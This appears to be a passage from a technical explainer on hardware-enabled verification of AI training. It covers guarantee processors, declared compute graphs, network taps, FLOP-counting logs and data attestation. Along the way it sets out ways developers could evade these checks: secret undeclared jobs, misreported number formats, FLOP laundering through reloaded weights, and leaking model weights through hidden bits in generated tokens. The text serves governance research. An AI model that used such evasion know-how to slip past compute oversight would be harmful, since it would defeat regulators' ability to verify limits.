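
Encryption protects the metadata, but the guarantee processor still has to determine which operations the chip performed. Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer's software declare every operation and that the guarantee processor check the declarations. Each declaration would specify the type of operation, the memory blocks it reads and writes, and details such as matrix dimensions and number format. AI chips perform a fairly small range of operations, so a fixed library could describe most of them.

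In a static declaration, the developer describes the entire computation before it begins. The guarantee processor can check the plan for violations first, and then only has to confirm that the chip follows it. PyTorch, which many developers use to build models, and Nvidia's CUDA already produce graphs of this kind. Static graphs suit computations that perform the same operations whatever the data, such as running a dense model for a fixed number of steps.

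Nobody can list the transfers in advance for a mixture-of-experts model that has its many sub-networks, called experts, on different chips. A small component called a router sends each token to a few experts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. A token's route through the cluster depends on a calculation the router makes when the token arrives, and the router's own parameters keep changing during training. If the router always picks the same number of experts, the plan could still give the total number of operations, but not which data went where.

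A more general limit comes from Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly determine how every possible program will behave. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for AI workloads, which are more regular than programs in general.

With dynamic declaration, the software declares each operation as the chip performs it. The log contains only the route that each token actually took, so neither routers nor Rice's theorem is an obstacle. However, the guarantee processor checks the log only periodically, so it may not detect a violation until after the violation has begun. The processor also has to read a block of memory before the chip overwrites it, which is difficult because developers overlap computation and communication to save time. Making the chip wait for each check would slow training.

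Opinion has moved towards dynamic logging. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, listed static analysis of compute graphs as one way to check limits such as a maximum FLOP count. Eight months later, Petrie and Aarne recommended that ambitious research focus on dynamic logging, which they expected to be the most significant breakthrough but also to need a lot of work before deployment.

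### Recomputing random portions

A false declaration would make the whole graph worthless, so the guarantee processor would repeat a random portion of each calculation and compare the results. For matrix multiplication, this takes very little compute. Suppose a chip multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Each of the almost 17 million entries in the result takes about 8,200 operations, so the full multiplication takes about 1.4 × 10^11. The guarantee processor could recompute 300 random entries with 2.5 million operations, or 0.002% of the work. If the chip had falsified 1% of the entries, this sample would include at least one of them 95% of the time.

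Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to have as much computing power as one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's total, which is plenty for such checks. The processor must choose its sample after the chip has produced the result, because a chip with access to the choice beforehand could calculate only those entries correctly. The comparison must also allow small differences, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change how they are rounded.

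Reading the chip's memory is a bigger problem. A guarantee processor on the network card would have to read it over PCIe, where a sophisticated attacker might feed it false data. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the server's owner, also blocked outside devices from reading the memory. They leave open how hard it would be to fake an entire graph if an attacker could falsify the memory readings but not the network traffic. Faking one multiplication may be easy, but its output feeds into later operations and eventually crosses the network, so the false values would have to stay consistent through all of those steps.

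Recomputation also cannot reveal undeclared operations. If a chip ran a secret job for a tenth of the time, every sample from the declared job would still match when recomputed. A verifier would have to compare the log with the chip's capacity, its power use or the data leaving through the interlock to notice the missing time.

If auditors were willing to trust the AI chip, the guarantee processor could use a simpler method. It could read the small programs, called kernels, that the server's main processor sends to the chip, without checking that the chip runs them. This would avoid the recomputation, but auditors would have to trust a large proprietary chip, and the separate guarantee processor was meant to make that unnecessary.

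### How large the graph becomes

Petrie and Aarne assume that a chip runs about 10 kernels a second and that each kernel takes 1 KB to describe, so each chip produces about 10 KB of graph data a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce 1 GB a second. A million chips would produce 10 GB a second, which is more than a solid-state drive can write, so no single device could keep a copy of the full graph.

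Each device could easily store its own part of the graph. At 10 KB a second, a chip would record about 86 GB in a 100-day training run. The device could keep this log in ordinary storage and a hash of it in a small protected memory, so that any later change to the log could be detected. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest using secure memory on the chip to protect a compute graph from forgery, but call for more research on making such memory reliable.

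The assumption of 10 kernels a second looks low. At half its peak speed, an H100 could complete the multiplication described above more than 3,000 times a second. If each multiplication needed its own 1 KB entry, a chip would generate over 3 MB a second, or about 31 TB in 100 days, and 100,000 chips would generate more than 300 GB a second. The smaller estimate holds only if one entry can cover hundreds of similar operations. A compact way to record repeated operations may therefore matter as much as storage.

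At either rate, the devices have to divide the checking among themselves. They could do this each time the developer saves a copy of the weights. Each guarantee processor would condense its own part of the graph and pass on only what is needed to check the rule. For a few rules, such as a limit on operations, each device can keep a running summary small enough to send with the data.

### Alternatives to a declared graph

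Petrie and Aarne consider three other ways to verify a workload. The simplest is to keep detailed logs and let people audit them. This follows a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, in which chips occasionally save snapshots of a model's weights so that an inspector can later check the developer's account of the training against them. Developers would not need to change how they work, and a skilled auditor might spot tricks that an automatic check would miss. But auditors would see much of what the company wants to keep secret, and they would need a long time to examine an unfamiliar model. To limit the exposure, the company could keep the logs on site and release them only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or hand them over after a delay.

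Another possibility is automatic scanning, which infers what a cluster is doing from its power use, memory use and traffic between chips. It requires no declarations and does not expose the company's secrets. However, its conclusions are only probable, and a developer wrongly flagged might have to reveal the real workload to prove the flag wrong. A developer could also keep altering a forbidden workload until the scanner passed it. Keeping the scanner's rules secret would make that harder, but a treaty partner may insist on seeing them. Regulators could also run improved scanners on old logs, so a company that escaped detection once might still be caught later.

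Developers could also build their models in a restricted programming framework that does not offer forbidden operations. For instance, if the framework made them state a model's size before training, checking a size limit would be trivial. This approach would produce few false alarms because most violations would be impossible to write, but developers would lose some freedom to try new methods. Adapting PyTorch would be quicker than building a new framework, but its programmers did not write it to withstand attacks by its own users.

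A dynamically declared graph offers more privacy than manual audits, stronger evidence than scanning and more freedom than a restricted framework. It is also the least ready of these methods, so Petrie and Aarne recommend using the others for early deployments while research on the graph continues.

### A guarantee processor under the memory

Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* (2025) proposes moving the guarantee processor from the network card to the chip's memory. AI chips keep their weights and intermediate results in stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the main processor. Petrie would put an open-source "guarantee chiplet", a small separate piece of silicon, under each stack. The chiplet could then observe memory traffic directly, take snapshots, read the instructions sent to the chip and recompute random samples of its work.

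This would solve the problem of false memory readings over PCIe, since the chiplet would not depend on the main processor or any other component to report the memory's contents. It could also read data that neighbouring chips exchange over NVLink, once they reach memory. The leading AI chips all use the same memory standard, so one design could serve several manufacturers. An attacker would have trouble reaching a chiplet under a memory stack without damaging the chip.

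Memory traffic on an H100 is more than 20 times the traffic over PCIe, so the chiplet could examine only a small sample in detail. It also could not be added to a finished chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changes built into AI hardware would take one to four years to reach all leading designs. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

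### The case against a shared trusted processor

All the designs so far need a processor that both the developer and the verifier trust. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft posted on LessWrong, argues that researchers should largely give up on building such processors for use between rival states. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a flaw in a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, without adding any circuits, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to the draft, nuclear arms control experts have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A guarantee processor that recomputes matrix operations and runs updatable software would be far more complex.

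*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes an alternative. Taps on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world would hash the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. The developer would keep the data, and the verifier could later pick any hash and demand that the developer submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much data the centre handles.

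Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because simple optical parts keep either from cheating. A passive splitter, which divides a beam of light in two, gives the developer a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the developer can confirm that the data contains only correct hashes. The tap also has to overwrite parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, which requires random numbers that neither side controls. To generate them, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the tap combines the two.

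Taps at the edge of a data centre record only what goes in and out, so they do not produce a compute graph. The developer has to explain that traffic afterwards by repeating the computation. A secret training run could go ahead inside, and the taps could help only when someone tried to take out the result. Even then, Cankaya and colleagues found that a developer could hide about 0.1 bits in each token a model generates, because repeated computations do not match perfectly. In the worst case, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days. Exact repetition would close this gap, and Cankaya and colleagues report progress towards it. They also plan taps for the network inside the data centre, which would capture some of the same traffic as an interlock.

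So far they have a Python simulation that processes 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. They expect a small hardware demonstration to take a few engineers a few months. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is a version of the LessWrong draft published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It also relies on network taps by default and makes checks of the chips' memory optional.

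The objection to trusted chips is strongest between hostile states, which could corrupt a factory or a supplier. A national regulator dealing with a domestic company has less reason to fear such hidden flaws. It may prefer a guarantee processor, which produces a finished statement, over a store of hashes that someone has to investigate.

### The work remaining

Petrie and Aarne divide development into four projects, with these estimates of the labour:

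| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows signs of tampering | 2–10 |
| Study of existing network cards | 2–4 |
| Open-source guarantee processor | 10–40 |
| Language for compute graphs, with a system for checking them | about 20 |
| Tools to translate kernels into that language | about 4 |
| Automatic checks of basic rules | 4 |
| Automatic checks of more complex rules | 10 or more |

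The total is about 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts and testing them in a data centre. The suggested budget is $10 million to $100 million, which is small for the AI industry. The greater uncertainty is whether chipmakers and cloud companies would cooperate.

They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, so that it could go into the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. This was ambitious by their own estimates. If integration proved straightforward, they expected deployment within two to four years of April 2025, or between spring 2027 and spring 2029. If it proved difficult, deployment would have to wait for chipmakers to build the system into new designs.

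The 2024 memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. According to the Substack article *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, developers successfully demonstrated an early one in November 2024. Projects in the field received about $4 million that month from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use. Such measurements can help distinguish types of workload, but they do not identify the data a chip read or the chips it sent its results to.

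## How a design would count the operations behind a model's parameters

Petrie and Aarne work out one rule in detail. It limits the operations that go into a model, and it uses a running summary that the chips send with their data.

Petrie and Aarne's protocol counts every operation that could have influenced a model's parameters, regardless of the job's stated purpose. It would be simpler to have developers declare how many chips they have and what the chips are doing, but those declarations could be false. A company with its own data centre could claim that 80% of its chips answer customers' questions and 20% train a model, when all of them are working on one training run five times the size of the declared one. It could also describe successive stages of a long run as unrelated projects.

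### The protocol

The protocol has five steps:

1. The operator switches each chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again.
2. The interlock creates a new session ID for the chip and sets that session's count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock puts its whole log in front of the data. The log lists every session that could have contributed to the data, with a count for each.
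4. The receiving interlock merges this log with its own. It adds any session it doesn't have yet and, where both logs list the same session, keeps the higher count.
5. When data leave the cluster, the guarantee processor signs a certificate that contains the log.

The total for a block of data is the sum of the counts in its log. Petrie and Aarne give an example of how a single running total could count the same operations twice. Chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With running totals, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate entries, B's log lists 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B. A already has the first entry, so it adds only the second and gets the correct total of 3,000.

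The error would grow quickly in a real run. Suppose that in each round, two chips each perform one operation, and each then adds the other's running total to its own. After 40 rounds they have performed 80 operations between them, but each counter reads more than two trillion.

With three chips, the rule about keeping the higher count starts to matter:

| Step | A's log | B's log | C's log |
|---|---|---|---|
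| A performs 2,000 operations | A 2,000 | B 0 | C 0 |
| A sends its result to B and C | A 2,000 | A 2,000, B 0 | A 2,000, C 0 |
| A performs 600 more, B 1,000 and C 500 | A 2,600 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, C 500 |
| B and C send their results to A | A 2,600, B 1,000, C 500 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, C 500 |

A's total is 4,100, which is correct. The logs from B and C still list A's old count of 2,000, but A keeps its own figure because it is higher. Adding running totals instead would have given 8,100. If C now exports its result, the certificate will show only 2,500 operations, because B's work and A's last 600 operations never reached C and cannot have influenced its result.

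Distributed databases use a similar structure, called a grow-only counter. Keeping the higher value gives the same answer whatever order the messages arrive in, even if some arrive twice. If a chip fails, the other chips' logs still include the work it had already reported.

The new session ID in step 2 prevents an undercount. Suppose chip A restarts with its old ID and a count of zero, then performs 1,500 operations. Another chip that still has "A: 2,000" in its log would keep the higher figure, and the 1,500 new operations would not be counted. With a new ID, the log would have two entries, which add up to 3,500 operations.

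A chip may also go on computing while it transmits. The log goes out first, so later operations could affect the end of a message without appearing in its log. The interlock would add a margin to the chip's count in advance and stop the transmission if the chip exceeded that margin. It would also hold back incoming data until the transmission ended. If a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and takes 10 milliseconds to send a message, the margin is 10^13 operations. Across 100,000 chips, the margins would overstate the total by 10^18 operations, a ten-millionth of a 10^25 limit. The error would not build up, because each new count replaces the old one.

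### The size of the log

Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, plus one bit to show whether the source is a chip or outside data. That makes about 28 bytes per source, or 28 MB for a million sources, which Petrie and Aarne round up to 30 MB. Twelve bytes are more than enough for the count, since they can hold numbers up to about 8 × 10^28. Eight bytes would be too few, because a chip performing 10^15 operations a second would exceed the maximum in about five hours.

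However, the number of sessions can be much larger than the number of chips. Meta's Llama 3 training run used 16,000 chips and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. With one session per chip, the log would be about 450 KB. If Meta had power-cycled the entire cluster after each interruption, the log would have grown to about 7.5 million entries, or 209 MB. Old entries have to stay in the log because the work they record is still part of the model. *Breaking the Scalability Barrier of Causal Broadcast for Large and Dynamic Systems* (2018) describes the same growth in other networks that track which messages influenced which.

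Each entry for outside data takes up more space because it needs a 32-byte hash. In the run of 975,000 batches described earlier, recording one hash and 12 bytes for the amount of data per batch would add about 43 MB.

Computer scientists call this kind of log a vector clock, although theirs usually counts events instead of arithmetic operations. According to *Efficient Timestamps for Capturing Causality* (2016), Bernadette Charron-Bost proved that some patterns of communication require one entry for every participant. Her proof is about the order of events, so it doesn't prove the same for operation totals, but it suggests designers will struggle to shrink the log without losing accuracy.

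Petrie and Aarne consider 30 MB insignificant beside the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. That is reasonable for the largest transfers in training, when copies of a model share their updates. But *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes other exchanges, such as those between the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, as medium-sized.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much difference this could make. It has 58 layers with experts, and each layer requires one exchange to send tokens to the experts and another to return the results, so each forward pass of a batch requires 116 exchanges. Each token is sent as 7,168 numbers (Liu, Gala and colleagues, *Communicate the Change*, 2026), or about 14 KB at two bytes per number. Suppose 64 chips each process 4,096 tokens and send every token to eight experts. By a formula in *Piper* (2026), a paper on training such models, each pair of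 chips would exchange about 15 MB, or 7 MB in each direction. A 28 MB log would be four times the size of the 7 MB it accompanied. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) estimates that these exchanges already take 20–60% of training time before optimisation.

Messages are smaller still when a model generates text, which developers often do to produce training data. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) found messages of 128 KB to 1 MB in tests across several servers. A 28 MB log would be roughly 30 to 200 times as large.

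One remedy is to summarise groups of chips, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. If each rack of 72 chips counted as a single source, a million chips would need only about 13,900 entries, or 390 KB. The total would be less precise, because it would include the work of all 72 chips even when a result came from one.

Another is to send only the entries that have changed since the last message to the same recipient, a technique that *An Optimal Vector Clock Algorithm for Multithreaded Systems* (2019) credits to Singhal and Kshemkalyani. This could work well for DeepSeek-V3. If the 64 chips hold a complete copy of the model, they receive data from the rest of the cluster only when the copies share their updates. Until then, only the chips' own 64 entries change, and these take up less than 2 KB. The full log would be sent with the large transfers, adding little to their size. But each interlock would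 have to keep track of what every recipient had received.

Chips could also send a single number with each message and leave the full history to be reconstructed later. *Tracing Distributed Algorithms Using Replay Clocks* (2024) warns that this takes a lot of computation. It would also give up the protocol's main advantage, which is that each chip has a usable total during the run.

### Data from outside the cluster

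Training data, saved weights and users' messages all enter the cluster from outside, and any of them may have been produced by earlier computation. A file of weights might have taken 10^25 FLOP to produce. If the interlock treated it as ordinary data, a developer could reset the count by exporting a model and loading it again. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering".

Developers also have honest reasons to reload weights, for instance after a crash. If the saved weights came with a signed certificate, the interlock could check the signature and restore the old log. Petrie and Aarne offer two options for handling data without a certificate.

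The first is an auditor's statement. The interlock hashes the incoming data and logs the hash and the amount of data. An auditor inspects the data, perhaps by checking the sources of a random sample, and certifies that people produced it. A verifier can later match the auditor's hash with the one in the log. Certification is harder if the data mix human-written and machine-written text, since a sample may not reveal how much computation went into the rest.

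The second is an enforced delay, which doesn't require anyone to judge where the data came from. An auditor only has to confirm that they saw the hash a certain time ago, and an entry in a public blockchain could serve the same purpose. The delay makes it slow to build a large run out of smaller ones.

In Petrie and Aarne's example, the system stops every run at 10^26 FLOP, and a run can't use outside data until three months have passed. A developer could reach 10^27 FLOP with 10 runs, which have nine gaps between them, so the waiting would take 27 months. Petrie and Aarne calculate that the developer would need 10 restarts, taking at least 30 months. Their figure of 30 months is correct if the developer must also wait before the first run, for example because its training data are new.

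On 100,000 chips that each perform 5 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 23 days. Ten such runs and the nine gaps between them would take almost three years, while one continuous run with the same total FLOP would take less than eight months. The developer could use the chips for other work during the gaps.

Developers might also try to combine simultaneous runs. Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds could be enough to hinder this, because chips that train a model together exchange data constantly. The interlock could impose such a delay by itself if it had enough memory to hold the incoming data. However, a developer with ten clusters could train ten models separately, wait three months once and then merge the finished weights. The merged model would probably be worse than one trained in a single continuous run, but the developer would have put 10^27 FLOP into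 it in less than four months.

Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation or a long delay, provided the log kept a running total. But a file's size is a poor guide to the computation behind it. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones with about 800,000 samples, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). If the samples average 5,000 tokens of four bytes each, that is 16 GB of text. R1's 671 billion parameters would take up 671 GB at one byte each. An allowance of 20 GB would therefore keep out the weights but admit enough text to pass on much of the model's ability.

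### From a detailed log to "fewer than L operations"

The receipts described earlier would hide details that a log gives away, such as how many chips a developer had and how often they failed. For the three-chip example and a limit of 5,000, they would be:

1. Chips A, B and C contributed 2,600, 1,000 and 500 operations to result K.
2. Result K took 4,100 operations.
3. Result K took fewer than 5,000 operations.

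A guarantee processor signs the third after checking it against the second. The developer gives the verifier only the third, which identifies K by its hash so that the verifier can tell which model it refers to. The verifier cannot tell whether the total was 4,999 or 12.

This privacy depends on agreeing on the limits in advance. A verifier that could request receipts for any limit could try 2,500, then 3,750, then 4,375, halving the range of possible totals each time. Ten requests would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

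The guarantee processors also need to keep the detailed logs after issuing the receipt. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, trains one copy with a further 2 × 10^24 and another with a further 10^24, then averages their weights. The detailed logs show that both copies came from the same base, so the merged model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and is below a limit of 10^25. If only the totals remain, a guarantee processor cannot rule out that the two copies were trained separately from the start. It would have to add 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24, and the model would appear to exceed the limit at 1.5 × 10^25.

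Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could also enforce a limit by blocking any operation whose result would exceed it. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, for example, the processors would block a merge of two models that were each under the limit if their combined log exceeded it. A receipt for one model cannot show what else the developer has trained, so Petrie and colleagues would combine receipts with compute accounting across all the chips.

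### What the chip counts as an operation

The protocol assumes that each interlock has an accurate count of the operations its chip has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking this count from the chip's performance counters, the kernels it runs or its power use. The first two methods rely on the AI chip, which the interlock was supposed to treat as a black box, and power use gives only an estimate.

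An overstated count can make a compliant developer appear to break the rule, but it can't make a receipt for "fewer than L" operations false, as an understated count can.

Nvidia engineers have tested how well performance counters measure computation. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, measured the share of time that a chip's Tensor Cores, its matrix-multiplication units, were busy, and adjusted it for clock speed. The result is a percentage of the chip's peak speed. To turn it into a number of operations, one needs to know the peak, which depends on the number format. For an H100 running at half its peak for an hour, the same reading could mean any of these:

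| Number format | Peak operations per second | Operations in the hour |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 (a reduced-precision version of 32-bit) | 4.9 × 10^14 | 8.9 × 10^17 |
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^18 |
| 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | 3.6 × 10^18 |

A developer that used 8-bit numbers but declared TF32 would reduce its recorded count to a quarter of the true figure. The guarantee processor would therefore need separate evidence of the format, for example from recomputing samples of the work.

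Even with honest declarations, a switch to lower precision changes what a limit means. On Nvidia's newer GB200, Pedersen and colleagues found that operations ran 1.8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with TF32, and 6.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. A developer that moved from 16-bit to 4-bit would use up its operation limit more than three times as fast, although its model would not necessarily improve three times as quickly.

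The chip also performs operations that a formula based on the model would leave out. Software pads matrices with zeros to fit the hardware, and the chip multiplies the zeros too. For large matrices with convenient dimensions, Pedersen and colleagues found that this added 2–3% to the operation count on average and at most about 9%. For other large matrices, the average was about 5%.

Recomputing intermediate results to save memory can add much more. If the chip repeats the whole forward pass, in which the model processes the tokens, it performs eight operations per parameter per token instead of the usual six. A run that the formula puts at 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP would then show up as 1.01 × 10^25 on the hardware counter.

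Formulas can be less accurate than counters. Pedersen and colleagues compared the two methods on 608 training jobs. The overall averages were almost identical, at about 25% of peak speed, but the figures for individual jobs differed by an average of 6 percentage points. For one job on 288 chips, the training software reported 54% and the counters 26%. The software's formula used 2,048 numbers per token for the experts instead of the actual 512, which overstated the number of operations about threefold. Correcting the formula lowered the software's figure to 18%, well below the counters' 26%.

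Researchers also disagree about what a formula should include. *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* (2026) puts the training compute of one small model at 1,112 billion FLOP per sequence under one common convention and 638 billion under another. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from them. The compute figures in *Planner-R1* (2025) include the learning but not the generation, which should require compute of a similar order of magnitude, according to the paper. A legal limit would have to specify a convention, and the guarantee processors would have to apply it to what the hardware reports.

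### Failed attempts and borrowed models

The protocol can give different totals for the same work. Suppose a developer runs ten attempts at a maths problem and trains on the only correct answer. If one chip makes all ten attempts, its count includes them all. If ten chips make one attempt each and only the successful chip sends anything, the log includes only that attempt. Requiring every chip to send its log, even after a failed attempt, would ensure all ten are counted but would increase traffic.

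Crashes create a similar ambiguity. If the chips stay on, their counters include the work lost since the developer last saved the weights. If the operator power-cycles the chips and reloads the saved weights with the old log, the total omits that work.

The largest differences arise when one model helps to produce another. If a large model generates a single answer inside the cluster and another model trains on it, the large model's entire log becomes part of the new model's history. If the developer copies the same answer in from outside as plain text, none of that log comes with it. The interlock would record a hash, but the hash adds no operations:

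| Case | Total with the earlier logs | Total without them |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained with 10^24 FLOP on answers from one that took 5 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| A model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP on synthetic data that an older model, itself trained with 2 × 10^25, used 5 × 10^23 to generate | 2.45 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 |
| The merged model described above, with a shared base of 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 × 10^24 | Almost nothing |

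The first column may be the better guide to risk, but it would overstate the legal total in the EU. To apply the EU's rule, a guarantee processor would have to exclude the sessions that trained the parent but count those that generated private synthetic data. It could not distinguish the two from session IDs and operation counts alone, so the log would also have to record each session's purpose.

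## How a record could tie training to approved data

An operation count needs only totals, but a claim about data needs a record of everything the chips read. The basic chain has four links:

1. An auditor or regulator examines a dataset, computes its Merkle root and signs the root.
2. During training, a trusted device hashes every document in each batch and records the hashes.
3. For each document, the developer supplies a membership proof that leads from the document's hash to the signed root.
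4. The verifier checks the auditor's signature, the device's signature and the proofs.

The auditor should sign information about the dataset along with the root. In *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), an authority signs the root together with a description of the dataset and its administrative identifiers. A regulator could add the date, the rule it applied and how it inspected the data. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on tampering with a sound classifier's training data, includes each recording's label in its hash, so changing a label also changes the root. The training program checks the root before it loads anything and stops if the root is wrong. Publishing the root in a log that allows only additions would prevent anyone from quietly replacing it.

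Take a tree of eight documents like the one described earlier, and suppose a batch contains documents 3 and 6. The proof for document 3 has three steps:

| Step | The verifier has | The developer supplies | Together they give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hash of document 3 | Hash of document 4 | Joint hash of 3 and 4 |
| 2 | Joint hash of 3 and 4 | Joint hash of 1 and 2 | Joint hash of 1 to 4 |
| 3 | Joint hash of 1 to 4 | Joint hash of 5 to 8 | The root |

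If the result matches the signed root, document 3 belongs to the approved set. Proving document 6 separately would take another three hashes, but the developer can prove both documents together with four: one for document 4, one for documents 1 and 2 combined, one for document 5, and one for documents 7 and 8 combined. The verifier can compute the other hashes it needs.

For a billion documents, each path has 30 steps and takes 960 bytes, so separate proofs for all of them would total 960 GB. If the run reads the whole dataset, the developer can instead hand over the 32 GB list of document hashes, and the verifier can recompute the root from it.

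The device has to hash each document separately. If it hashed the whole batch together, the verifier could not connect the resulting hash to the tree without seeing the batch.

### Three claims about the data

A developer might claim that it used approved data, that it used only approved data, or that the approval was sound. The chain above provides most of the evidence for the first claim, but it doesn't show that the chips learned from the batches they read. A training program could load an approved batch, let the device hash it and then discard it. A compute graph could supply the missing evidence by linking each batch to a weight update, provided the guarantee processor checks the update by recomputing parts of it.

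To show that it used *only* approved data, the developer needs a complete record: hashes of everything that entered the cluster, the history of the starting weights, and logs from every chip that contributed. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, gives the example of a developer who trains on privately scraped data first and then on the trust's data. Every membership proof for the trust's data would be valid even though the developer had also used the scraped data.

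Proving that a run left out one particular document is easier in theory. If the tree stores its hashes in numerical order, the developer can show the two neighbouring hashes that the document's hash would fall between. But, as with the viral genomes left out of Evo 2, this rules out only an exact copy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proof that a model did not train on given data as an open problem. The proof also doesn't cover later updates to the model. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, point out that people whose data has been removed from a model must check every later update to be sure that nobody has put it back.

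A signature cannot show that the approval was sound, because that depends on how the auditor chose and read the documents, what standard they applied and whether they were independent of the developer. Namazi and colleagues assume an honest authority.

Developers can also misuse data that an auditor has approved. A developer could train on one document 10,000 times, or order the documents to push the model in a certain direction, as researchers demonstrated in 2021. An approval could therefore limit repeats and specify how the training program picks its batches. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* lists this sampling policy among the facts a developer should sign. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) propose counters that enforce a quota for each source on every pass through the data.

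### What happens to the data before training

The documents an auditor reads are rarely the data that chips receive. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) lists filtering, deduplication, normalisation and tokenising among the steps in between. *FLUX* (2026), a pipeline for preparing web text, applies 12 filters and cleaning steps. Some discard whole pages, while others delete lines or tidy line breaks. Another pipeline, described in *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), removes navigation links and social media counters. If the auditor signed the raw pages, removing a page's navigation links changes its hash, so it no longer matches the approved one.

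| Step | Effect on the hashes | What a signed statement could record |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes documents, which changes the root; line-level filters also change the documents that remain | Filter code and settings; hashes before and after |
| Deduplicating | Removes copies and near-copies, which changes the root | Method and similarity threshold; which copy stayed |
| Tokenising | Turns text into numbers, so every document gets a new hash | Hash of the text; hash of the tokens; the tokeniser's vocabulary file |
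| Shuffling | Changes the order, and with it the root | Random seed that produced the order |
| Packing | Joins and cuts documents to fill sequences of fixed length, so a sequence matches no single document | Which tokens of which document fill each sequence |

Steps that only remove or reorder documents cause few problems, because the surviving documents keep their hashes and their membership proofs still lead to the original root. Steps that rewrite the data cause more trouble. If a developer packs a document of 3,000 tokens and one of 2,500 into sequences of 4,096, one sequence will contain all of the first document and 1,096 tokens of the second, and the other 1,404 tokens will start a new sequence. A device that hashes these sequences will record two hashes that no auditor has seen.

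The remedy is to extend the chain to every stage of the data pipeline. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, each stage signs its output before the next stage uses it. Balan and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which each stage checks the previous stage's commitments (such as hashes), does its work, commits to the result and proves that it did the work correctly. A verifier could then follow the statements from the approved root to the training batches. In 2025 Balan and colleagues knew of no pipeline that covered the whole route, and they listed the step from raw data to training data among the main gaps.

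A signed step can still be wrong. An example in the same paper is a photo that loses its camera's signature when someone crops it. The editing software can sign the new version, but an attacker who has compromised that software can sign any picture. Text is easier to check because many of the steps give the same result every time. An auditor could pick random documents, repeat the tokenising and packing, and compare hashes. Deduplication is harder to spot-check because the decision to keep a document depends on the rest of the collection. Filters that use an AI model may score a borderline document slightly differently on different hardware.

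The auditor could avoid most of this by inspecting the data after all processing, since software can turn tokens back into readable text. But any change to a filter or the tokeniser would then require a new approval, and developers change these often. A sensible compromise may be to sign the documents after cleaning and before tokenising. Only tokenising, shuffling and packing would remain, and these take little compute to repeat.

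### Data that does not exist when approval is given

A model that starts from trained weights also depends on the data used to train those weights. Namazi and colleagues tested their system by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 800 biomedical examples. An authority's signature on those examples would cover only a tiny part of the finished model's training data. To support a claim about all of a model's training data, a developer has to start from random weights, supply a data record for the starting weights, or persuade the regulator to accept the starting weights without one and identify them by hash.

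Synthetic data raises a different problem. If a model writes 10 million documents halfway through a run, their hashes cannot be in a tree that an auditor signed beforehand. The developer could pause while the auditor inspects the new documents and signs a second root. Alternatively, the auditor could approve the generating model, its prompts and its output filters in advance, and the compute graph would then show that the text came from them. This is a weaker check than reading the documents, because a generator that learned from forbidden material may reproduce it. The auditor would therefore have to take the generator's training data into account before approving it.

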